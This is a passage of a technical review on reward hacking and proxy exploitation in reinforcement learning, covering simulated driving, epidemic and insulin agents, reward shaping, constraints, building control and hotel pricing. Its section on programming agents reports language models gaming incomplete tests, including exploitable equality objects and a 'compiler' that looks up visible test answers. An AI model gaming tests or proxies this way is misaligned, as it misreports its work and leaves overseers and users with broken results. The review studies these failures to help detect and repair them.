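The epidemic agent's proxy included health and the economy but not political cost. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did well on health and the economy. But their restrictions were high when there were few public signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues think could cause unrest. A public health official might still prefer the larger network's policy.

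The insulin agent's move to safer but costlier treatment, described earlier, involved no sudden change.

In Riverraid, the true reward, which is the game score, rose with the proxy for surviving with little shooting, except when agents exploited the bug that froze the plane. The proxy looks at least as bad as the ones above, because it discourages destroying enemies, the usual way to score. But the game also awards points for passing checkpoints, and larger networks earned more of these because they steered better and survived much longer.

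### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks do not always produce more capable agents, so they varied three other things, each in a single simulator.

When an agent in Riverraid was trained for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues derive this pattern from the geometry of training. The proxy appears to be one of those that did no harm when only network size varied. If so, a proxy that seems safe with larger networks may still fail with longer training.

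In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control by rounding its chosen acceleration to smaller steps lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly the same. In the epidemic simulator, testing more of the population gave the agent better information about infections, but the true reward tended to fall slightly, again with no clear change in the proxy. These two results are weaker evidence of exploitation, because the agents lost true reward without gaining proxy reward.

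### Why a good correlation was not enough

Pan and colleagues tested whether agents exploit only proxies that have little to do with the goal, which would be less worrying. For each agent, they took one saved copy from the first 1 percent of training and one from when the proxy reward was highest. They ran each copy 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs.

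The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was positive in most cases, including some where the true reward fell as networks grew. It was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but still high. Only the average-speed proxy on the slip road had a negative correlation. The correlation was still somewhat informative, since there was no hacking when the two rewards were very highly correlated and the most hacking when they were negatively correlated.

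A high correlation can be misleading because it is measured across runs of the same policy, whereas training replaces one policy with another. In this invented example, each policy drives in heavy, normal and light traffic.

| Traffic | Policy A: average speed, commute | Policy B: average speed, commute |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 26 m/s, 130 s | 27 m/s, 160 s |
| Normal | 28 m/s, 115 s | 29 m/s, 145 s |
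| Light | 30 m/s, 100 s | 31 m/s, 130 s |

Within each policy, the proxy, speed, correlates perfectly with the true reward, shorter commutes. But switching from policy A to policy B raises speed by 1 metre per second in all three conditions and makes every commute 30 seconds longer.

Another weakness of correlations from early in training is that the agent hasn't yet learned the behaviour that will break them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measured the correlation in the same traffic simulator under a reference policy that imitates human driving. Higher average speed went with shorter commutes because human drivers rarely stop on a slip road indefinitely. The correlation no longer held when an agent trained to maximise speed learned to stop there indefinitely.

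Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for this kind of proxy, but they compared whole runs of their own learning agents. Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments of human-like driving. The correlation between two rewards therefore depends on the policy that produced the data as well as on the reward formulas.

### How much weight the 2022 results can bear

Laidlaw and colleagues also reproduced the exploitation in three of the four simulators. Their reference policies imitated a model of human driving, a mix of real and hand-written epidemic measures, and a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) numbers are better, and each row has its own scale.

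| Simulator | Reference policy | Agent trained on the proxy | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

In all three simulators, training on the proxy was much worse than imitating existing practice. But Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size in each simulator, and they adjusted the training settings to make sure hacking occurred, so they could test ways of preventing it. Their results confirm that proxies like these can fail badly, but don't show whether larger networks make failure more likely or how often it would happen with ordinary settings.

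The original trends also rest on fairly few agents. To test detectors, Pan and colleagues had between 10 and 23 policies per proxy that they could clearly label as acceptable or problematic.

A more basic objection is that the researchers wrote the true rewards themselves, so a fall in true reward matters only if the formula measures something people care about. This objection hardly weakens the slip-road result. Laidlaw and colleagues use only commute time as the true reward, while *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also includes gentle acceleration, but any sensible true reward would penalize leaving cars stuck indefinitely. The epidemic result is less secure because it depends on how much weight political cost deserves.

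The insulin result depends entirely on which objective is treated as the true reward. Pan and colleagues use medical risk as the proxy and expected cost as the true reward. In the same simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues use health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) makes the same choice as Laidlaw and colleagues and describes an agent that sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

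If health is the true reward, the larger networks in the 2022 experiment improved it. The experiment's own summary table gives the objective as minimising health risk. Either choice of true reward is defensible for some patients, but a result that reverses with that choice is poor evidence for a general trend. Excluding this result, four of the remaining eight proxies caused harm, and all four showed phase transitions.

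### Programming agents

Most of the newer evidence on whether more capable agents exploit a proxy more comes from language models that write programs. For these models, the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests, and the true goal is a program that works.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming-contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy. They left three loopholes in these tests, one of which allowed a program to return an object that counts as equal to any correct answer. A more complete set of tests provided the true reward. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of the proxy tests but less than 10 percent of the more complete set.

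By the end of training, hacks made up 8 percent of the solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent from one with 7 billion, and 65 percent from one with 14 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 after about 100 training steps and fell to 0.12 with further training, while its proxy score rose to 0.86.

This extends the 2022 trend to a different kind of agent, but the evidence has limits. Beigi and colleagues call the effect of size threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies or how sharp it is. Their figures also suggest that the 14-billion-parameter model had extra training in following instructions and the 7-billion-parameter model did not. If so, size may not explain all of the increase between them.

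By contrast, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that more capable agents exploited a proxy less. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but more capable models passed more of the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was therefore smaller for more capable models, although it never disappeared. The study measured capability only roughly, using each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

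This gap can reflect limited ability as well as exploitation. A weak model may build features that work separately but fail together because it cannot do any better, not because it has given up a better policy to raise its proxy score. Other failures were clearly exploitation, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. The smaller gap of stronger models may therefore reflect greater competence as well as less cheating.

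Zhao and colleagues also gave agents more steps to improve their programs against the visible tests. The gap remained, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. A better model and more optimisation both make an agent more capable, but only the better model reduced the gap in this experiment.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, small language models could earn reward by solving problems or by hacking. Models that had switched to honest solutions went back to hacking when those solutions earned too little reward. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer, returned to hacking. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step made both models return to hacking sooner.

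Greater capability can therefore make exploits easier to find, but it can also increase the reward an agent gets from honest work. Which effect is larger may depend on how high an honest policy can score on the proxy. On the slip road, stopping can score higher than merging, so even a more skilled driving agent would do better by stopping. In the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, a correct program passes every visible test, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by cheating. Honest work could also get full marks on the contest problems of Beigi and colleagues, but their 14-billion-parameter model never scored more than about half on the complete tests, so it still gained by cheating.

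The claim that reward hacking generally gets worse as agents improve is still a hypothesis. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, defend a version of it, arguing that a simple score cannot capture everything people value and that stronger optimisation pushes models towards whatever the score misses. This argument offers a plausible mechanism but no measurement of the trend. Dharna and colleagues also warn that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" old failures, but their evidence is a collection of individual cases.

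*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in evaluating language models, draws no general conclusion about scale from the hacking rates of different models, because those models also differ in training, prompting and design. It reports that in a test of tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of the same size with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The additional training is therefore a more likely cause of the difference than scale.

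## Can shaping terms, penalties or constraints repair a proxy?

A designer who finds an agent exploiting its proxy will usually try to edit the reward first. The obvious edits are to add a bonus for progress, or to penalize or limit a bad outcome. The one kind of bonus guaranteed not to distort the goal can't repair a faulty proxy, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Penalties and constraints can repair a proxy, but only if somebody has identified the harm, found a way to measure it and chosen a sensible penalty size or limit.

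### Bonuses that an agent can collect in a loop

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to speed up learning or steer behaviour. Suppose an agent decides how many servers a website rents. Its reward falls by the rent it pays and by 0.3 for each backlog of requests that forms. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the agent clears a backlog. The agent then gains 0.7 from every backlog it lets form and then clears, plus any rent it saves by running too few servers. It earns no bonus if it prevents backlogs, so it learns to let them form.

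In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The shaping reward had looked reasonable, but the agent rode in circles and collected the same reward repeatedly.

The remedy is to charge the agent for undoing its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is the discounted difference:

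F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the server example, let Φ be 1 when there is no backlog and 0 when there is one. With γ = 1, shaping adds 1 to the reward when a backlog clears and subtracts 1 when one forms. These terms cancel over the loop, leaving only the original charge of 0.3.

With discounting, the shaping rewards around the loop no longer sum to exactly zero. At γ = 0.99, letting a backlog form and clearing it one step later gives −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.0199. Two steps without any backlog give the same total, −0.01 − 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0199, so the shaping term still gives the agent no reason to prefer the loop.

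### Why the best policy stays the same

The general proof is a short sum. Over T steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of shaping terms, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

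Shaping a task that ends requires setting the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise, if the server agent's task stops at midnight, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards it for having no backlog at that moment, whatever happened during the day.

Ng and colleagues also show that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without knowing more about the environment. Any other added term makes a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use an ordinary bonus safely.

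Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two Q-learning agents. One receives potential-based shaping. The other receives none, but its initial value estimates are raised by Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are valuable. An accurate guess speeds up learning, and the agent can still correct an inaccurate one with enough experience.

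*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a potential can also depend on time without changing the best policy, but that a method for converting any bonus into potential form turned out not to keep this guarantee. One response is to fade the shaping out completely by the end of training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) surveys shaping terms that change as the agent learns, and considers it unresolved how their rate of change relates to the stability of learning.

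### A wrong objective survives the shaping

The same proof shows why potential-based shaping can't fix a proxy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the effect on the expected return J of a policy π as

J′(π) = J(π) − (average potential of the starting state)

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that shaping preserves the order of all policies, good and bad, because the last term is the same for all of them. Whether a proxy is hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define it, depends only on how it orders policies, so a hackable proxy stays hackable after shaping, with the same pairs of policies in the wrong order. In the slip-road task, a potential that rises as the car nears the motorway might help an agent learn the approach sooner, but stopping at the end would still score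 higher than merging.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides a small demonstration with a robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is the number of cells that look clean to a cheap sensor, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

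Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. One always covered dirt, and the other always delivered it. Their proxy scores were nearly equal, at 24.0 and 23.9 respectively, but their true scores were 0 and 3.6.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network on the proxy, with a shaping potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or to the bin. The shaping made learning practical because random moves on the grid rarely led to reward. After 500 practice runs of 40 steps each, the agent covered two patches of dirt and delivered none.

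### Several learners

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so the usual reference point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are held fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and shaping doesn't change its best response. This applies to each agent, whether one of them receives shaping or all do.

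Shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose two neighbouring traffic lights work well if both favour north–south traffic or both favour east–west traffic, and badly if they differ. Both matching arrangements are equilibria, even if one moves many more cars. A potential that rewards short north–south queues leads each light to try north–south settings more often early in training. Once one light settles on those settings, the other does best by matching it, and neither can then do better by switching alone.

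Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier experiments in which shaping made agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium. But a poor potential can lead a group to a worse one, and more experience may not correct this, although it would for a single agent. If every equilibrium is bad for some outside party, such as the customers of the agents' owners, no potential will lead the agents to a good one.

### A fixed price or a fixed limit

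To change what the agent is aiming for, the designer needs a term that does reorder policies. A weighted penalty subtracts w times some measured cost c, such as degrees outside a comfort range, from the reward at every step. A constraint keeps the reward as it is and sets a limit d on the expected total of the cost. The resulting constrained Markov decision process is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

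where J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected total cost, usually discounted.

A common way of solving this combines the two in a single formula, the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

We look for the policy with the highest L when λ takes the value that minimizes L for that policy. If a policy exceeds the limit, J_c − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound and the policy can't be the solution. If a policy respects the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0 (or at any λ if the cost is exactly at the limit), where it equals J_r. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within the limit.

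Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a downhill step of size η gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. If λ were fixed, the agent would be training with a penalty of weight λ, since the term λd is the same for every policy. The constraint is in effect a penalty whose weight is adjusted during training.

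An invented heating example shows the difference. Suppose that limiting discomfort to C degree-hours a day takes 20 + k/(C + 1) kilowatt-hours of energy, where one degree-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. Let k be 16 in a mild week and 36 in a cold one. An agent that minimises energy plus w times discomfort will choose C = √(k/w) − 1.

| Week | Penalty with weight 4 | Limit of 1 degree-hour a day |
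|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 degree-hour, 28 kWh | 1 degree-hour, 28 kWh, λ = 4 |
| Cold | 2 degree-hours, 32 kWh | 1 degree-hour, 38 kWh, λ = 9 |

The penalty and the limit give the same result in the mild week. In the cold week, discomfort doubles under the penalty because its weight stays at 4 kWh per degree-hour. The limit holds discomfort at 1 degree-hour by letting the weight, λ, rise to 9. A building manager can probably say how many degree-hours are tolerable more easily than how many kilowatt-hours each is worth. However, λ rises only while the update is running. A policy that finished training in mild weeks has a weight of 4 built in, so it will let discomfort grow in the cold, as a fixed penalty does.

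### What a limit on expected cost allows

A limit on an expected total does not cap the amount at any particular step. An average of 1 degree-hour a day could come from 99 days of perfect comfort and one day with 100 degree-hours. That day might lead to some complaints in an office, but it could spoil the stock in a store of medicines.

Discounting loosens the limit further. With 15-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99 on the cost, a violation a day from now counts 38 percent as much as one now, and a violation a week from now about a tenth of a percent as much. The agent also has to estimate its expected cost from experience, and if that estimate is too low, it can exceed the limit without λ rising. While λ is still climbing from a low value, the agent routinely breaks the limit, which matters if it is learning on real equipment.

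The one exception is when the cost can never be negative and the limit on its expected total is zero. A policy that meets this limit avoids violations with probability 1. Such a policy may not exist, and in the heating study below none did.

### The constrained quantity as a proxy

An agent rewarded for saving energy will tend to settle at the least comfortable conditions the constraint permits, so those conditions have to be acceptable for as long as the agent stays there. If the constraint omits something that matters, such as humidity, the agent can sacrifice it just as it could under an incomplete reward.

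Osei's cleaning robot shows how much depends on knowing the exploits beforehand. A second agent paid a penalty of 2 for each patch of dirt that it covered, and for any dirt that it was still carrying when time ran out. Counting each of these as a cost of 1, Osei proves that in every run

gain in proxy = true reward + cost

Each patch the robot handles ends up covered, delivered or still in its hands, and the equation holds in all three cases. A hard cap of K on the cost would therefore guarantee a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K in every run, which is far stronger than a limit on the average. Osei trained an agent only under the fixed penalty, not under such a cap.

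The penalised agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches of dirt. It still incurred a cost of 1, so by Osei's own equation it had picked up dirt that it never delivered. The reported numbers are not quite consistent, because both agents finished with a proxy score of 23 on the same layout, yet Osei gives their proxy gains as 2 and 3. A penalty can make an exploit unattractive without helping the agent find the honest alternative, and the result here also depended on training the agent on demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, where newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, the true score drifted back towards that of the unpenalised agent.

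The equation holds because Osei designed the environment and could list every way of fooling the sensor, which designers of real systems can rarely do. If the robot could also push dirt behind a cupboard, the proxy would rise and the cost would stay at zero.

### Twelve weights for one heat pump

In building control, designers usually set penalty weights by trial and error. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way. They set out to measure how much the choice of weight matters compared with the choice of algorithm and the choice between a penalty and a constraint.

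The simulated house is in Brussels and measures 192 square metres, with a heat pump, floor heating and no cooling. Every 15 minutes the controller sets how hard the heat pump runs. The permitted temperature range is centred on 22.5 °C and narrows when the family is at home. The cost is the number of degrees outside the range, added up over time.

One controller used model predictive control (MPC), which plans 24 hours ahead with a model of the building, carries out the first step and then plans again. The other two used the reinforcement learning algorithms SAC and DDPG. Liebeskind and colleagues ran all three with a penalty at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, and then in a "hard" version meant to allow no violations. For SAC and DDPG, the hard version was the Lagrangian method with a limit of zero and λ capped at 100. For MPC, it was a penalty with a weight of 1,000. They also trained SAC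 and DDPG with a fixed penalty weight of 100. The table gives averages over three two-week test periods and, for SAC and DDPG, five training runs each.

| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat-style controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.3 |
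| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

At a weight of 2, the three algorithms' energy use differed by at most 2 percent. Switching from that weight to the hard version raised energy use by 7 percent for MPC, 30 percent for DDPG and 33 percent for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

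The conclusion holds for energy at that weight, but the table also shows large differences between algorithms. With a weight of 2, the learners produced about twice as much discomfort as MPC while using nearly the same energy. In the hard versions, they used 20 to 22 percent more energy than MPC and were still less comfortable. MPC had better information, including forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, so these results don't isolate the effect of planning versus learning.

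Calling the constraint "hard" also needs qualification. Some test periods can start with the house above the permitted range, and a heat pump that only heats can't cool it down, so no policy can bring the expected violation to zero. With a limit of zero and a cost that is never negative, the update can only raise λ, which reached the cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The constraint therefore became a penalty whose final weight Liebeskind and colleagues had set when they chose the cap. They acknowledge this, and say that the energy difference for the learners depends on it. A positive limit would let λ settle by itself, but the specification would then allow a set amount of discomfort instead of prohibiting it.

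At the lowest weights, the penalty failed as a misweighted proxy usually does, because the optimal policy was not to heat at all. Discomfort came to 2,390 degree-hours over two weeks, an average of about seven degrees outside the comfort range. MPC began to heat between weights of 0.070 and 0.107, and the learners began at lower weights. Most of the change in energy use happened between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, so a small adjustment in that region could change the building's behaviour a good deal.

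Beyond a weight of 0.4, extra comfort took much more electricity. Between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one degree-hour took 0.0004 to 0.003 kWh per square metre, or at most about 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard version took 13 kWh per degree-hour with MPC and about 75 kWh with DDPG. Few families would pay for 75 kWh of electricity to avoid being one degree too cold for an hour. A designer who specifies "no violations" may not realise that it can require this much electricity.

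These results come from one simulated house in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other buildings. A Lagrangian method will probably still depend on its cap wherever designers set a limit that no policy can meet.

### Two live cooling plants

DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested constraints on real machinery in two live cooling trials, where the reward counted only energy use. Luo and colleagues decided against penalties because facility managers found it very hard to put a value on each constraint violation.

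Instead, the agent filtered its options at every step. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the constraints on actions. For each one, a group of neural networks predicted the plant's energy use and the sensor readings to which the other constraints applied. The agent discarded a combination unless

(average prediction) + α × (disagreement between the networks) ≤ limit

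Suppose chilled water has to stay below 8 °C and α is 1. The agent would keep a combination with an average prediction of 7.6 and a disagreement of 0.3, but discard one with the same average and a disagreement of 0.5. When it compared the energy use of the remaining combinations, it made a similar allowance for disagreement and sometimes picked a less certain one in order to learn.

This applies the constraints at each step, so it avoids the weakness of a limit on the average. The agent could guarantee that it met the constraints on actions because it chose the actions itself, but the constraints on sensor readings held only when the predictions were right. The building's own management system checked each action again and could change it before it reached the equipment.

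Many of the problems came from the constraints. Sometimes they conflicted, and the filter left the agent with no permitted action. They also ruled out some settings that the old hand-written controller was using without trouble. Luo and colleagues found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the constraints. One rule forbade switching chillers on or off more than once every two hours, so deciding how many to run required a longer forecast than most other settings, which needed only 5 to 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues gave that decision to a set of hand-written rules and left the remaining settings to the agent.

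A constraint can also be a proxy. A limit on water temperature is in practice a limit on a thermometer's reading, and the sensors were unreliable. Thermometers drifted over the months and jumped when somebody recalibrated them, some sensors stuck at one value, and some reported in different units from the constraints. An agent that looks for the cheapest permitted settings may therefore end up relying on a thermometer that reads too low.

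To measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and the old controller for three months at each site. They excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and similar demand for cooling. The agent used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Both controllers sometimes violated the constraints on sensor readings, about equally often.

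Savings elsewhere could be larger or smaller. Engineers had tuned the old controllers before the trials, so an average plant may have more to gain. But the agent saved most in cool weather and at low demand, and the trials ran in the season between hot and cold weather, so a full year with a hot summer might bring the figure down. As Luo and colleagues say, the trials were too short to show which safeguards mattered. They judged comfort by whether the agent respected the managers' constraints. This supports the claim that the agent didn't save energy by breaking those constraints, but it doesn't rule out discomfort that no constraint covered.

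### Newer results

*A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha, 2025) reports a much larger saving for a plant that cools nine buildings at an Australian university. Its reward ranks the constraints by importance. At each step the agent receives a penalty only for the most important constraint it is breaking, and power use affects the reward only once the agent has met the hard constraints. The designer therefore doesn't have to weigh every constraint against every other. The penalties are still finite, though, so an agent that adds up rewards over time could in principle accept a violation now in exchange for savings later.

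Over a two-month evaluation, the agent used 66.5 MWh, 28 percent less than the 92.4 MWh used under the university's existing rules. It ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the existing rules did, for short periods when demand was very low. Musgrave and colleagues describe no live control of the plant. They trained the agent with forecasts of the buildings' demand and power curves fitted to past data, so the 28 percent saving isn't comparable with the 9 and 13 percent from the live trials.

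Higher chiller efficiency explains only part of the saving. The chillers delivered on average 8.8 units of cooling per unit of electricity under the agent and 8.0 under the existing rules, which would save roughly 9 percent for the same amount of cooling. Musgrave and colleagues attribute the rest to a closer match between cooling supplied and cooling demanded. This is a real gain if the old rules were overcooling the buildings. But if the demand estimates are too low, part of the saving would be cooling that the occupants needed, and the reward has no term for room temperature.

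In a more recent field trial in an occupied house, MPC saved 18.1 percent of energy and a reinforcement learning agent that used a model of the house saved 20.9 percent, according to Liebeskind and colleagues, who cite the trial. The confidence intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't show that either method is better. It suggests that learned control can save energy in a lived-in home, not just in a large commercial plant, although one house is weak evidence of how much other homes would save.

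## How can exploitation be noticed when the score looks good?

Designers can penalise or limit an exploit only after someone notices it, and the reward alone won't reveal it. Operators can learn more by examining how the agent earned its score and how its actions differ from those of a trusted policy. But a difference may also be harmless, an improvement or a sign of poor training, and current detectors don't reliably distinguish these from exploitation.

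### Two hotels, one of them learning

In *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, Zhu and Chang (2026) built a simulator in which two hotels compete for the same guests. Each has 100 rooms to sell over 30 days. Every day, each hotel posts one of seven prices, from 100 to 220 in steps of 20. About seven potential guests arrive on an ordinary day. Each books a room at one of the hotels or leaves without booking, and is more likely to book a cheaper room.

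A learning agent sets Hotel A's prices. Hotel B follows a fixed, hand-tuned rule that raises its price as its rooms run out, as the stay date approaches and as demand rises. The agent observes Hotel A's remaining rooms and booking pace, the state of the market and, in the later designs, Hotel B's last three prices. It never observes how many rooms Hotel B has left, although Hotel B's price depends on that number.

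Hotels commonly track three numbers:

occupancy = rooms sold ÷ rooms available

average daily rate = room revenue ÷ rooms sold

revenue per available room = room revenue ÷ rooms available

The proxy here is revenue per available room (RevPAR), which equals occupancy times the average daily rate. Very different ways of running a hotel can therefore produce the same RevPAR. A 100-room hotel has a RevPAR of 98 whether it sells 98 rooms at 100 or 70 rooms at 140.

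The first agent, a deep Q-network, learned to charge 100 every day. It filled 98 percent of its rooms and earned 98.3 in revenue per available room (RevPAR). With more random exploration during training, its RevPAR rose to about 104, with 95 percent of rooms full and an average rate of about 109. Hotel B typically has a RevPAR of about 108, with 77 percent of its rooms full and an average rate of 141. A manager who looked only at RevPAR would see a shortfall of about 4 percent and might accept it, but the occupancy and average rate show that the agent is filling the hotel with cheap bookings.

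This could matter to the owner, because RevPAR excludes the cost of serving guests. Suppose each occupied room costs 20 to clean and supply. The agent's RevPAR of 104 then leaves a profit of 85 per available room and Hotel B's 108 leaves 93, so the agent's shortfall doubles to about 8 percent.

### Repairs that failed, and why copying was one of them

Zhu and Chang tried several other repairs. They let the agent learn from rewards summed over five steps, which brought RevPAR close to Hotel B's in a pilot, but the agent used almost the same mix of prices whatever its situation. They then added a penalty for undercutting, equal to the rooms sold times the square of the number of price steps below a reference price, so selling three rooms at two steps below incurred a penalty of 12. They adjusted the weight on this penalty during training, as in the Lagrangian method. The agent earned 107.7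 against Hotel B's 107.1, but it still distorted the price distribution, and Zhu and Chang found the penalty brittle. When they gave the agent a forecast of Hotel B's price, it earned slightly more than Hotel B by filling more rooms at a lower average rate, which didn't satisfy them either.

They also dropped the reward and trained a network to predict Hotel B's price. Charging the most likely price matched Hotel B's actual price 78.14 percent of the time, compared with 69.50 percent for drawing a price at random according to the predicted probabilities. But charging the most likely price produced a RevPAR 1.84 above Hotel B's, while the random draws came within 0.22 of it.

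The more accurate copy can be further off overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that in situations the agent can't tell apart, Hotel B charges 120 in 60 percent of cases, 140 in 30 percent and 160 in 10 percent, depending on its remaining rooms. Always choosing 120 is right 60 percent of the time, while drawing prices at random in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46 percent of the time. But the first method gives an average price of 120, and the second gives 130, the same as Hotel B's.

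Hotel B's hidden stock does seem to cause most of this uncertainty. In their follow-up in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, Zhu and Chang (2026) report that a predictor with only the agent's information was right 76.9 percent of the time, and adding the number of rooms Hotel B had left raised this to 95.5 percent.

The distortion from copying was small, though. Zhu and Chang compare how often the two hotels used each of seven prices and add up the differences, ignoring signs. Half of this total is the share of one hotel's prices that would have to change to match the other's distribution. That share was about 1.6 percent for the copy that always chose the most likely price and 0.9 percent for random draws. The most likely price varies with the situation, so even a copy that never randomises uses several prices over a month.

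### Paying for distance from the market

The repair that Zhu and Chang settled on keeps the trained predictor fixed and uses its probabilities, π_M, as a reference. The agent's policy π is also a set of probabilities over the seven prices, and its reward each day is

(price × rooms sold) ÷ 100 − β × KL(π, π_M),

where KL(π, π_M) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_M(a)), summed over the prices a.

The KL divergence is zero if the agent's probabilities equal the predicted ones, and it grows as the agent favours prices with low predicted probabilities. In the example above, always charging 120 gives a divergence of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. With β at 30, the value they chose, this subtracts 15.3 from the reward each day. A room sold at 140 adds 1.4 to the reward, so the agent would need to sell about 11 extra rooms a day to make up for it, which is more than the usual number of arriving guests.

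The repaired agent earned a RevPAR of 108.2 against Hotel B's 108.1, and their occupancy and average rates were also nearly equal. Changing only about 1 percent of the agent's prices would have made its price distribution match Hotel B's. A simpler bonus for choosing prices to which the predictor assigned high probability left RevPAR 2.3 below Hotel B's.

With such a strong penalty, the agent is almost drawing prices at random from the predictor's output, and learning from revenue adds little. In the follow-up, random draws from the predicted prices, without any reinforcement learning, did as well as the repaired agent to within the variation between training runs. The repair had a measurable advantage when Zhu and Chang gave Hotel A 120 rooms, which made exact copying too cautious, and it raised RevPAR from 91.3 to 92.0.

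### Exploitation or poor training?

Zhu and Chang present the hotel as a case of an agent gaming its score. Proxy exploitation, as defined so far, would require the agent to raise RevPAR at the expense of something that matters more, but most of the agents trained on revenue alone didn't raise RevPAR.

| Pricing method for Hotel A | RevPAR | Occupancy (%) | Average daily rate |
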